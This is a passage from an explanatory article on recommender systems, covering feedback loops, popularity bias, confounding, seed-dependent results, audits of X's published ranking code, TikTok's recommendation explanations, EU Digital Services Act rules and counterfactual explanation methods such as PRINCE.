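People can rate or watch only what the platform shows them, so better labels would not remove the second problem, exposure bias. The bias in today's records affects tomorrow's recommendations, which in turn shape later records.

Suppose a viewer likes repair and dance videos equally and watches half of each kind that appears. By chance, the first 100 videos in the feed include 60 about repair and 40 about dance, so the log records 30 repair watches and 20 dance watches. If each later feed follows the proportions of the previous watches, the split stays at 60 to 40 indefinitely, and the viewer seems to have a lasting preference for repair videos when the difference arose by chance.

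Ranking can make this worse, because the highest-scoring videos take most of the places. Suppose each kind of video gets a share of the next feed proportional to the square of its watch count. The share of repair videos then rises to 900 ÷ (900 + 400), or 69 per cent, then to 84 per cent and then to 96 per cent, even though the viewer's taste has not changed.

Dividing watches by showings would reveal the mistake, since the viewer watched half the videos of each kind throughout. But the fourth feed contains only four dance videos, and the viewer has a 1 in 16 chance of ignoring all of them. As the feed becomes more lopsided, there is less evidence to correct it.

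Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) studied this problem in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. "Algorithmic confounding" means that the training records mix people's preferences with the effects of earlier recommendations. In their simulations, training on such records made people's choices more alike and the recommendations less useful. Simulations can show that this feedback loop may have these effects, but how large they are depends on the assumptions about how people choose.

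The TikTok experiments provide newer evidence from a live platform. An account that searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results and then watched every cooking video in its feed received 89 cooking videos in the next 200. An account that skipped everything received 17. For sports betting, the figures were 89 and 3. Kaplan and colleagues also had some accounts skip a topic for 200 videos and then start watching it again. They counted a "relapse" if such an account received significantly more videos on the topic than an identical one that kept skipping. Accounts relapsed in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Relapses were less common after an account used "Not interested".

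These experiments confirm that the feed responds quickly to how an account reacts to it. They do not show how the feed affects people, because the accounts were programs that followed fixed instructions. A person who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them, so a relapse is not always a mistake, but it is more serious for someone trying to give up gambling.

Feedback loops also make it harder for researchers to find a baseline that the algorithm hasn't influenced. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. The algorithm therefore partly shapes even a chronological list of posts from followed accounts, as well as the Following feed in the study of values.

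The most direct remedy is to keep showing some videos that the model would not have chosen, as in Kuaishou's random experiment and YouTube's reserved place for new videos. This interrupts the loop, but viewers like some of the recommendations less.

### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular, even for people who would prefer something less well known. In the six-viewer example, video A has a higher repair value than video B only because one more person watched it. The recommender would therefore show A first to a newcomer who likes repairs, and A's lead would grow if the newcomer watched it.

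Views on real platforms are very uneven. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a 2022 study in which the top 20 per cent of an account's videos received 76 per cent of its views on TikTok and 73 per cent on YouTube. An account's most viewed video had on average 64 times as many views as its median video on TikTok, and 40 times as many on YouTube. These figures do not measure bias, since some videos are better than others, but quality need not be the only cause. In the essay's simulation, posts with the same chance of being shared spread through the same network and reach very different numbers of people.

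Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, looked for features that represent popularity inside SASRec, the sequential model that relies on the order of a person's history. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the model's viewer embeddings, then made two artificial versions of every history. One replaced each item with a randomly chosen popular item, and the other with an unpopular one. Both were as long as the original, so any consistent difference in the features had to come from the choice of items.

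For each feature, they calculated

d = (average strength with popular items − average strength with unpopular items) ÷ typical standard deviation

If a feature averages 0.8 for popular items and 0.3 for unpopular ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for both, d is 2. The method weakens features with a positive d and strengthens those with a negative d, with the largest changes where d is furthest from zero. When the adjustment is set to 1.5, the feature with the most extreme d moves by 1.5 standard deviations. If that is the feature in this example, a strength of 0.8 falls to 0.425.

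The table compares this method with adding random noise to the features. The Gini index is 0 if every item is recommended equally often and approaches 1 if a few items make up nearly all the recommendations.

| Data and method | Ranking quality | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Films, original | 0.117 | 0.749 |
| Films, popularity adjusted | 0.111 | 0.668 |
| Films, random noise | 0.111 | 0.739 |
| Music, original | 0.625 | 0.586 |
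| Music, popularity adjusted | 0.604 | 0.483 |
| Music, random noise | 0.602 | 0.588 |

The targeted changes spread recommendations much more evenly than noise did, for about the same loss of accuracy. A milder version, which changed only half of the features, lowered the Gini index for films to 0.732 without reducing accuracy. Switching off features linked to popular items made recommendations more even, and switching off those linked to unpopular items made them less even, so these features affect what the model recommends.

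The experiment used film ratings and music listening, not a video feed. It also tested only one round of recommendations, so it does not show whether the adjustment would stop popularity from building up again after retraining. The accuracy scores may understate how good the method's recommendations are, because a recommendation counts as correct only if it matches the person's next recorded choice, and people seldom choose obscure items they have never come across.

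### Shared circumstances that look like shared tastes

Collaborative filtering relies on the idea that people with overlapping records have similar tastes. Their records may also overlap because something else influenced what they all watched. Statisticians call this confounding, and it can go unnoticed for a long time because the predictions may still be accurate.

Suppose 1,000 people watch a weather forecast during a storm, and the storm has cut off the electricity of 800 of them. Of those without power, 40 per cent also watch a video on repairing a generator. Only 2 per cent of the other 200 do so. The chance that someone who watched the forecast also watches the repair video is

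0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.324

A model trained on these records can learn to predict that about 32 per cent of forecast viewers will watch the repair video. If engineers test it on other people from the same week, the prediction holds, because the test records contain the same mixture of people with and without power. A month later the power is back, and only 2 per cent of forecast viewers watch the repair video, so the prediction is 16 times the actual figure. The earlier test could not have revealed this problem, because the model could pass it without distinguishing an interest in generators from the need for one.

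News events affect viewing briefly, but other circumstances can affect it for years. If a grandfather watches repair videos on a tablet during the week and his granddaughter watches cartoons on it at weekends, cartoons are a good prediction for that account until she gets her own tablet. Someone who watches two-minute clips at breakfast may have no time then for anything longer, but would welcome a documentary in the evening. A model that does not take the time of day as an input may infer that this person prefers short clips in general.

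Even a deliberate reaction can be ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a person who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammy Awards. The person may be interested in the awards, the artist or the dress, and each interest suggests a different next recommendation.

Engineers can reduce these errors by adding the time, device and place to the inputs, although they have to know which circumstances matter. Frequent retraining helps once conditions have changed. A model retrained every few minutes will stop promoting the generator videos soon after the power returns, but it will also have started promoting them sooner when the storm began.

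A platform can test the cause more directly with a controlled experiment, by showing the repair video to randomly chosen people and comparing those with and without power. Similar difficulties arise when platforms choose the weights for their ranking formulas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates from ordinary logs are precise but biased by unrecorded differences between people and between sessions. Experiments avoid that bias, but they must be so large and long that a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights.

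### Wrong predictions and wrong scoring rules

A poor recommendation can come from a wrong prediction or from how the system uses a correct one. In the storm example, the model overestimates how many people will watch the repair video. In the study of values on X, the model may correctly predict that someone will reply to an infuriating post, but the mistake is counting that reply as a reason to show the post.

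Li and Gao's simulation of X's 2023 system helps separate the effect of a model's predictions from the effect of the rule that combines them. They trained one model to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes, then kept its predictions fixed and changed only the rule. Any difference in exposure therefore came from the rule.

The model's predictions reflected a real difference in how people responded to posts linking to reliable and unreliable news sites. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to unreliable sites, compared with 46 per cent for reliable sites. The model likewise predicted a lower probability of a reply for posts linking to unreliable sites (0.238 against 0.282) and a higher probability of a repost (0.323 against 0.303).

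The researchers' alternative to X's additive formula multiplies the whole score by a number between 0 and 1, which is small if the points from replies and quotes fall below a threshold:

new score = old score × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(reply and quote points − threshold) ÷ scale))

Suppose the additive formula gives two posts a score of 1.0 each. The first gets 0.8 points from replies and quotes and 0.2 from likes and reposts, and the second gets the reverse. With a threshold of 0.5 and a scale of 0.1, the first post scores 0.95 and the second scores 0.05, although the predictions are unchanged.

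When Li and Gao instead kept the additive formula and set the weights for likes and reposts to zero, the change had only 6.9 per cent of the new rule's effect on the difference in exposure between the two groups of posts. But the new rule mostly rearranged the middle of the ranking. At least 98 per cent of the posts in the top fifth stayed there, so someone who reads only the first few posts would notice little change.

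In the paper's data, posts linking to unreliable sites had on average about a third as many impressions as posts linking to reliable sites, although the paper's title implies that misinformation spreads faster. The new rule widened that difference. The study also does not measure how often X's own predictions are wrong. Its model used 18 inputs, while the real system uses several thousand. The researchers did not retrain the model on the behaviour that each rule produced, so the results leave out any feedback loop.

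Li and Gao also checked whether their rule would demote false claims. A language model rated the claims in 400 posts, and the rule did not move the misleading ones down more than the others. They then examined 851 posts with Community Notes, the fact-checking notes that X's users write. These posts depended less on likes and reposts than similar posts without notes, so the rule would move them down slightly less. Few replies were a sign of an unreliable website, but not of a false claim. Li and Gao concluded that predicted engagement carries little information about truth, and that a ranking model would need other inputs to demote misleading claims.

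## Why the reason for a recommendation cannot simply be read off

Li and Gao could separate a model's predictions from its scoring rule because they had rebuilt the system themselves. Explaining why a model recommended a particular video to a particular viewer is harder, even when the model is tiny. The six-viewer model has only 20 numbers, two for each viewer and two for each video. None of them is labelled "repair", so they don't show whether the model recommended video B to viewer 3 because that viewer likes repair videos. Viewer 3's score for B also depends on what viewers 1 and 2 watched. A second copy of a larger model, trained on the same records, might recommend something else. Outsiders cannot see most of a real platform's system.

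Full access would mean having the code, the learned numbers, the engagement records and enough computing power to retrain the model. It would remove only some of these difficulties.

### Factors without names

We called the two factors "repair" and "dance" because we knew what the videos were about. The model stores only two unlabelled numbers, and a different pair of factors would work just as well.

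To see this, picture each viewer and each video as an arrow on graph paper, starting at the centre. The repair number gives the distance across and the dance number gives the distance up. Turning all the arrows by 45 degrees gives each of them two new numbers:

new first number = 0.707 × (repair − dance)

new second number = 0.707 × (repair + dance)

| | Repair | Dance | New first number | New second number |
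|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer 3 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Viewer 4 | 0 | 1.404 | −0.993 | 0.993 |
| Video B | 0.615 | 0 | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| Video D | 0 | 0.615 | −0.435 | 0.435 |

Viewer 3's score for B is now 0.557 × 0.435 + 0.557 × 0.435 = 0.485, exactly as before. The score for D is still 0, because the two products cancel out. The same holds for every viewer and video. A dot product depends only on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them, and turning both arrows together changes neither. For any rotation R,

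(Ru) · (Rv) = u · v

The penalty on large numbers also stays the same, because it depends only on the arrows' lengths. Training therefore favours no particular set of axes, and the random starting numbers can determine which set results.

In the turned model, repair fans are at one end of the first axis and dance fans are at the other, so someone inspecting it might name that axis "repair versus dance". Anyone who watches a lot of either scores high on the second axis, which could reasonably be named "heavy viewing". These names fit the turned model as well as "repair" and "dance" fit the original. If the original were turned by 20 degrees instead, each axis would be an uneven mixture of repair and dance, with no obvious name.

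The choice of axes also affects which factor we say produced a recommendation. The repair factor supplies all of viewer 3's 0.485 on the original axes, but each factor supplies half on the turned axes.

Researchers can choose the axes by a convention, such as making the first axis account for as much of the viewing as possible. This usually determines the axes in real data, but not in the six-viewer example, where repair and dance account for equal amounts. Even when it does, someone still has to work out what the axes mean.

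Turning the arrows does not change which videos lie close together, but stretching the axes can, and some models allow both. Describing a video by its neighbours can therefore be arbitrary too. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for the usual measure of closeness, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. In the earlier example, a gardening video had a weight of 0.5 on each factor, which gives it a cosine of 0.707 with B. If we double every video's repair number and halve every viewer's, all the scores stay the same, but the gardening video moves to (1, 0.5) and its cosine with B rises to 0.894. If we instead halve the videos' repair numbers and double the viewers', the cosine falls to 0.447.

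Whether a model has this freedom depends on its penalty. The formula used for the six-viewer table penalises the viewers' numbers and the videos' numbers separately, so stretching changes the total penalty and training settles on one scale. Another common formula penalises only their product, which stretching leaves unchanged. In experiments, the second formula has predicted new behaviour better, so engineers have good reason to use it. For a model of this second kind with as many factors as items, Steck and colleagues found a permissible scaling in which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. They also simulated 20,000 people choosing among 1,000 items in five groups, and found that different scalings of a single trained model gave very different similarities between items.

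*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training is at fault, not the cosine, and proves that the freedom to stretch disappears if training forces every embedding to have the same length. X's retrieval model does this, so cosines between its posts are well defined. The freedom to rotate remains, since rotating an embedding does not change its length. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) advises researchers to rely on quantities that stretching and rotation do not change. For example, Steck and colleagues suggest comparing viewers by the full lists of scores the model gives them.

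The rotation argument applies exactly to the last step of a two-tower network, which is a dot product. Rotating the outputs of both towers together changes no retrieval score. The argument does not apply everywhere inside the towers, because many networks replace each negative number with 0 between layers. This changes (1, −1) to (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.414, 0), which has no negative number to replace, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. So we cannot freely swap the numbers inside such a layer for mixtures of them. A single number there is more likely to mean something, but it still has no label. Steck and colleagues expected cosines to be at least as unreliable in deep networks, where each layer may have its own penalty, but they tested only simpler models.

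Full access to the recommender would not be enough to name what its numbers represent, because the system does not contain the names. People have to supply them by comparing the numbers with titles, tags or facts about viewers, and sparse autoencoders can do only part of that work.

### Causes spread over other people's records

Even without names, we can try to trace a recommendation back to the records behind it. With six viewers, we can delete some records, fit the two factors again and see how viewer 3's score for B changes.

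| Records deleted | Viewer 3's score for B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.485 |
| Everything from viewer 1 | 0.447 |
| Everything from viewer 2 | 0.447 |
| Everything from viewers 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Only viewer 1's watch of B | 0.354 |
| Viewer 3's watch of A | 0 |
| Everything from viewers 4, 5 and 6 | 0 |

Deleting either viewer 1 or viewer 2 alone lowers the score by only 0.038, but deleting both lowers it by 0.485, more than six times the sum of the separate effects. Removing one viewer has little effect as long as the other remains. No single record is therefore the reason for the recommendation, and deleting viewers one at a time would make both look unimportant.

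Viewer 1's influence also depends on what we delete. If we delete only the watch of B, viewer 1 becomes another person who watched A but not B, which is evidence against recommending B to viewer 3. This weakens the recommendation more than deleting viewer 1 altogether.

The last row is stranger, because the dance viewers, 4 to 6, never watched a repair video. When they are present, the model needs one of its two factors for dance. Without them, it can use both factors for repair, and it reproduces the table exactly, including the 0 for viewer 3 and B. Deleting only one or two of them has no effect. The effect of deleting all three comes from limiting the model to two factors. The version with a penalty gives B a score of 0.326 and would give it the same score without the dance viewers.

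Engineers with full access to a real system could measure the effect of deleting any set of records, but they could not test every set, because the records of just forty viewers can be combined into more than a trillion sets. The results would also be a long list of effects that depend on one another, like those in the table.

A neural network's recommendations to one person can change when a single record of someone else's behaviour is deleted. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, trained four networks, deleted one randomly chosen record and trained them again. They kept all the random choices in training the same, so any change had to come from the deletion. They compared each person's rankings before and after using a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, where identical rankings score 1 and two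 random ones score about 0.5. With 192,602 records of visits to places by 2,106 people, the four networks averaged 0.78, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.93.

Accuracy hardly changed. In the results Oh and colleagues report for all four networks, the share of cases with the right item in the top ten changed by at most 0.32 percentage points.

The researchers suggest two causes. First, a changed record slightly alters one update to the parameters, which alters every later update. Deleting someone's first record therefore tended to have a larger effect than deleting their last. For LatentCross, a design that YouTube has used, the similarity was 0.86 after deleting a first record and 0.96 after deleting a last one. Second, training rewards a network for putting the right next item at the top but does little to determine how it orders the rest.

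Suppose that deleting a stranger's visit to a café moves a museum from ninth to fourth place on someone's list. The visit did affect the ranking, but citing it would be useless as an explanation because it doesn't show why this person might like the museum. Deleting some other visit might instead have moved the museum down. The datasets in these experiments were also small. A single record may matter less on a platform with billions of them, but the experiments did not test one that large.

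### Equally accurate models that disagree

A number called the seed determines the random parameters that training starts from. Changing the seed can change the six-viewer model's axes but not its scores, while in a neural network it can change the scores too.

Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, trained two networks twice each, changing only the seed. The networks were SASRec and GRU4Rec, which reads a history one item at a time. The researchers compared the 20 items that each pair of copies recommended to the same person and reported the overlap as a Jaccard similarity. Two lists that share 3 items contain 37 distinct items in total, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 37 = 0.08. The table converts the average similarities into approximate numbers of shared items. Precision is the share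 of recommended items that were right.

| Data | SASRec: change in precision | SASRec: shared items out of 20 | GRU4Rec: change in precision | GRU4Rec: shared items out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | 0.5% | 13 | 1.7% | 12 |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 0.3% | 15 | 0.2% | 10 |
| Foursquare, New York | 0.9% | 9 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Foursquare, Tokyo | 1.4% | 8 | 0.8% | 6 |

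For New York, GRU4Rec's precision changed by only 0.1 per cent, yet about 17 of the 20 recommendations were different. Accuracy sometimes changed more. For GRU4Rec in Tokyo, a measure based on the exact position of the right item changed by 4.7 per cent.

Such results are possible because the test checks only for the item the person actually chose next, so the other 19 can change without affecting the result. Much of the disagreement may be harmless, since a city has many cafés that would suit the same person equally well. But the seed is part of the reason the list contains one café and not another.

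The same thing happens in commercial systems. Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, compared duplicate models at Google that had the same design and training data. For each example, they divided the gap between the two predictions by their average:

relative difference = |prediction 1 − prediction 2| ÷ average of the two

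In one system for predicting clicks on advertisements, the predictions of duplicate models differed by an average of 17 per cent. For example, one model might predict a click rate of 9.15 per cent and its duplicate 10.85 per cent. If a model gives two videos click rates of 5.0 and 5.3 per cent, a duplicate could easily rank them in the opposite order.

Fixing the starting parameters does not solve the problem, because large systems train on many computers at once and the updates arrive in a slightly different order each time. More data does not solve it either. Shamir and Lin traced part of it to the step that replaces negative numbers with 0. This step has a sharp corner at 0, which means training can settle on many different sets of parameters, and small early differences can decide which one it reaches. Replacing the corner with a short curve reduced the average difference from 17 to 7.5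 per cent in one system and from 20 to 10 per cent in another, without making the predictions less accurate. Averaging the predictions of three networks had reduced the difference in the first system only to 12 per cent.

Similar disagreement occurs in a different ranking problem, matching drug molecules to proteins. In *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026), models that differed only in their seed had nearly equal precision, but their top-ten lists shared only about two molecules. Some results are more stable. *User-Adaptive Fusion of Multiple Foundation Models for Recommender Systems* (2026) looked at which people got better recommendations when the system drew on a large pretrained model, and found mostly the same group with a different seed (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8).

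*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) gives the name "predictive multiplicity" to the general problem of models that perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions. It repeats the statistician Leo Breiman's question of how we can tell which explanation is correct when several models fit the data equally well but each explains it differently. According to a later review, *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), equally good models often differ in how much each input mattered.

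Engineers with full access can identify and study the copy that made a recommendation. They can also train ten copies and see how many recommend the same video. If all ten do, the viewing records strongly support recommending it. If only two do, chance played a large part, and inspecting the model more closely would not change that. But training ten copies of a platform's model would be very expensive, and the copies would become even less alike in use, because each one's recommendations would produce different records for its next round of training.

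### Tracing X's code backwards

Companies also keep much of their systems secret. X has published more of its system than most, so Bekavac and Mayer could measure how much an outsider can learn from the code alone. They audited the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines.

They did not read it from beginning to end. In what they call a backwards walk, they started with the code that assembles the finished feed and followed each decision back to the code and data behind it. They checked that each component was connected to the feed, then followed its inputs until they either found the source or reached something that X had not published. They sorted the components into four classes:

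| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts more than 48 hours old are removed |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | A discount for accounts not followed, set to 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| III: interface only | A request to another system and the kind of answer it returns | Labels from X's language model, Grok |
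| IV: opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

Bekavac and Mayer traced a reply by a verified author to the feed of someone who does not follow that author. The 48-hour rule is in class I. The model that predicts 15 reactions to the reply is in class III because it runs on a separate system. The weights that combine these predictions are in class II. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. This leaves 56.25 per cent of the score, unless X has changed the settings.

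They found 13 dead ends, places where the working code depends on something missing from the release. One was the set of 30 ranking weights, which all defaulted to 0.0. Those defaults would give every post a base score of 0, so X must have set the real values elsewhere. The code listed the reactions that X predicted, but not which ones raised a post's score.

The treatment of verified accounts shows how a trained model can replace a readable rule. In March 2023, the code multiplied a verified author's scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code instead gives the author's verification status to the ranking model as an input. Verification may still raise or lower a post's score, but the size of the effect can't be read from the code.

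Old code can also mislead an auditor. The release contained 36 references to settings that were no longer defined, which looked like further dead ends but belonged to parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 feed no longer used. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked which code the feed still used, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned.

Grok's labels are harder to explain, because the code can remove posts that Grok marks as spam but does not define spam. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, likewise expressed doubt that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, because Grok's role in the ranking was unclear. Publishing Grok's instructions and parameters would help, but a language model may label the same post differently next time, so auditors would also need the labels that X stored when it ranked the post.

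Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the rewritten system that X published in January 2026, so we cannot just mark which of their 13 dead-ends have been resolved. But later releases filled some of the same gaps. In May, X added a program that runs retrieval and ranking from start to finish. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that the 13 August update added the working weights and the code that filters posts. Outsiders can now read how X weighs replies against likes, which they could not do with the 2025 code.

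Outsiders also can't use X's small demonstration model to reproduce a real person's feed. The filter code shows what happens to a post once a classifier has labelled it spam, but that label still comes from a trained model. New York University's CSMaP pointed out that the 2023 release lacked the engagement records, and publishing them would expose what individual people read and watched.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. In July 2026, Elon Musk promised to open all of X's code and let independent auditors check that it matched the live system. X had not yet named an auditor or described how the checks would work, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026). Hutchinson noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. PPC Land reported that Musk had promised in January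 to publish a new release every four weeks, but the updates described above came in May and August.

Full access to the missing weights, models and settings, which X holds, would remove most of this difficulty. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data that large platforms do not publish. Bekavac and Mayer present the dead ends they reached as a list of what to request.

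### Whether recommenders are hard to understand

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) describes three kinds of opacity. Companies and governments may keep a system secret. Most people cannot read code, so they may not understand a system even when it is published. Machine learning can be opaque even to experts, because a calculation with a huge number of parameters does not follow steps that a person would recognise as reasoning. Most of the dead ends in X's code come from secrecy. Unnamed factors, scattered causes and disagreement between copies come from machine learning itself, so an expert with every file would still face them.

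Arvind Narayanan takes an opposing view in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay on social media algorithms. He argues that these algorithms are "simple to understand" because we can say what they are trained to do and what information they use. On most platforms, they predict engagement and put the posts with the highest predictions first. Companies do hide details, but he treats that as a separate problem. People understand how cars work even though carmakers also keep many details secret.

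Burrell and Narayanan can both be right because they answer different questions. Narayanan explains what a recommender is optimized for, which is often enough to explain a pattern across many videos. For example, misleading thumbnails spread when YouTube trained on clicks, and people could see why without inspecting the model's parameters. Burrell's third kind of opacity concerns how a system reaches a particular result, such as showing a certain video to a certain viewer.

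When the piano lesson was scored with X's weights, 0.100 of its 0.231 points came from a prediction that the viewer would spend 25 seconds on it. Anyone can check that arithmetic with the published weights, but the weights don't show why the model predicted 25 seconds for this viewer rather than 10. The model based that prediction on unnamed features it had learned from many other people's records, and another copy of the model might have predicted 21 seconds. In Narayanan's comparison, a mechanic may find a single broken part in a car that won't start, but a recommendation may have no single part that accounts for it.

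Narayanan's claim is also limited in scope. The essay cites a 2016 study that tried to predict how often people would share a tweet. The best model explained no more than half of the variation and did hardly better than one that ignored what the tweet said. Narayanan also writes that researchers are not close to fully explaining the feedback loops between people and algorithms, partly because platforms give them too little access.

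## What explanations are available and how reliable they are

Viewers, engineers and outside researchers need different explanations. Viewers who wonder why a jazz video appeared get short messages and general descriptions. Engineers who are checking a model can delete records and run the model again. Outside researchers who suspect that a feed favours one political side usually have neither the records nor the model, so many of them create accounts and log what the platform recommends.

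An explanation is faithful only if it names something that changed the model's output. Suppose a piano lesson is recommended with the message "because you watched a jazz concert". If deleting the concert from the viewer's history would not change the lesson's score, the message is plausible but not faithful.

### Messages to viewers

In the six-viewer example, "because you watched A" would be a faithful explanation for viewer 3, because B's score falls to 0 without that watch. But the explanation leaves out viewers 1 and 2, who linked the two videos by watching both. A platform could not name those viewers without revealing what they watched.

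TikTok shows its messages in a menu option called "Why this video?". When the company introduced it, Social Media Today pointed out that TikTok said only that the listed reasons "may include" the real ones. A reporter for dot.LA, a technology news site, tried the option for a week and a half and found that some videos did not have it. For a sangria recipe, TikTok's reasons were that the reporter had shared similar videos and that the video was popular in the country. The reporter did send recipes to friends, so the first reason was at least true.

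TikTok has eight such reasons, according to *WhichTok?* (2026), a comparison of tools for collecting TikTok data. Four are that the viewer shared, commented on, liked or watched similar videos, and a fifth is that the viewer follows a particular account. The other three are that the video is recent, that it is popular in the viewer's country, and that it is a length the viewer tends to like.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked these reasons in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*. They used automated accounts, so they knew everything each account had done, and compared TikTok's reasons with the accounts' behaviour and with information about the videos. Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation. Many of the personal reasons did not match what the accounts had done. TikTok told one account "You commented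 on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended, although that account had never commented on anything.

That figure covers one false reason on one account, so it is not the overall error rate of TikTok's explanations. The comparison can also miss reasons that are true of the account but did not lead to the recommendation. If an account has liked ten cooking videos, "You liked similar videos" is true, but the model may have chosen the next cooking video because of viewing time. Only TikTok could check this, by removing the likes and running the model again.

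Generic reasons have a different weakness, in that they can also apply to videos that were not chosen. Suppose 80 of 100 candidate videos are popular in the viewer's country and ten of those 80 reach the feed. Saying that the ten are popular there doesn't explain why they were chosen over the other 70.

*WhichTok?* (August 2026) bases its criticism of the feature on the 2024 audit, so it does not show whether TikTok has corrected the messages since then.

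### Article 27 and the "main parameters"

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a more general kind of explanation. Under Article 27, online platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. This includes the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options viewers have for changing the parameters. If there are several ways of ordering the feed, viewers must be able to switch between them easily. As Bekavac and Mayer note in their study of X's code, Article 38 also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not use profiling.

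Under Article 27, the main parameters explain why a platform suggests certain information, but the platform does not have to give a reason for each video. The list of signals on YouTube's help pages is a general description of this kind. A tennis fan and a jazz fan read the same list and get different homepages, so the list can't explain the difference.

The same problem arises in the six-viewer model, which has only one main parameter, watch history. Watch history is a correct description of why viewer 3 gets B and of why viewer 6 gets D, so it doesn't explain why viewer 3 gets B instead of D. For that, we need to know which video viewer 3 watched and what its other viewers went on to watch.

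Viewers who can turn profiling off can compare their feeds with and without it. The comparison shows the combined effect of all their personal data, not the effect of any one record. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set conditions for this choice in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Under the guidelines, platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling, and stop collecting data for profiling while the other option is on. The EDPB adds that showing someone particular content may sometimes count as an automated "decision" under data protection law, notably when the consequences for that person are serious.

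Recent enforcement has focused on the harm feeds may do. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with videos about sadness, isolation or body image brings more of them. The finding concerns how TikTok assessed and reduced this risk, not whether its explanations are accurate.

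In July, MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported a Commission finding against Facebook and Instagram over addictive design, including personalised recommendations. Ireland's media regulator had opened its own inquiries into the two platforms' recommender feeds in May. Meta has asked a court to halt those inquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026). The Commission's cases could change what people see without giving anyone a better explanation of why a particular item was recommended.

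### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to a viewer's history that would have produced a different recommendation. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) presents a method guaranteed to find this change for a family of recommenders that use random walks, as YouTube did before it adopted item-to-item filtering.

The recommender stores people, products, reviews and categories as points joined by links. Each action, such as rating a product, creates a link. A product's score is the share of time that a random walker would spend there. The walker starts at the customer and keeps following links at random, with a 15 per cent chance at each step of jumping back to the customer. The recommender then picks the highest-scoring product that the customer has not already interacted with.

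Testing every combination of actions would be hopeless, because a customer with 30 actions has more than a billion combinations. PRINCE instead picks a rival product and calculates, for each action,

contribution = w × (recommended product's score − rival's score)

Here w is the chance that the walker follows the link that the action created. Both scores are for a walk that starts at the other end of that link, with all the customer's own links removed. If the contributions add up to more than zero, the recommended product scores higher than the rival. PRINCE deletes actions in order of contribution, largest first, until the total falls below zero. It repeats this for each rival and keeps the shortest list of deleted actions.

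In the paper's small example, a customer's two actions contribute 0.095 and −0.022. The total is 0.073, so the recommended product is ahead of its rival. Deleting the first action leaves −0.022, so the rival wins. The recommended product's score falls from 0.160 to 0.078, while the rival's rises from 0.085 to 0.110.

Deleting the largest contributions first works because one action's contribution does not depend on which others remain. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of rivals and slightly faster than the number of actions. An explanation for an Amazon customer took 0.6 milliseconds with five candidates and scores computed in advance. Computing the scores on request took about a minute.

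Ghazimatin and colleagues tested PRINCE on 500 Amazon customers and 500 users of the book site Goodreads. For Amazon, PRINCE had to delete 3.41 actions on average, compared with 4.62 for a simpler method that deleted whatever contributed most to the recommended product without considering the rival. In one case, the system had recommended a baby stroller. PRINCE identified the customer's high rating of a nursery storage unit as decisive, because without it a device for streaming television would have come first. The simpler method listed five actions, starting with a rating of men's hair paste.

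PRINCE's explanation depends on which products the engineers allow to replace the top recommendation. When the replacement had to come from the original top three, the average Amazon explanation contained 5.09 actions. When it could come from the top 20, the average fell to 1.80, because with more candidates it is easier to find one that can overtake the first. PRINCE also returns only one explanation, even when several are equally short.

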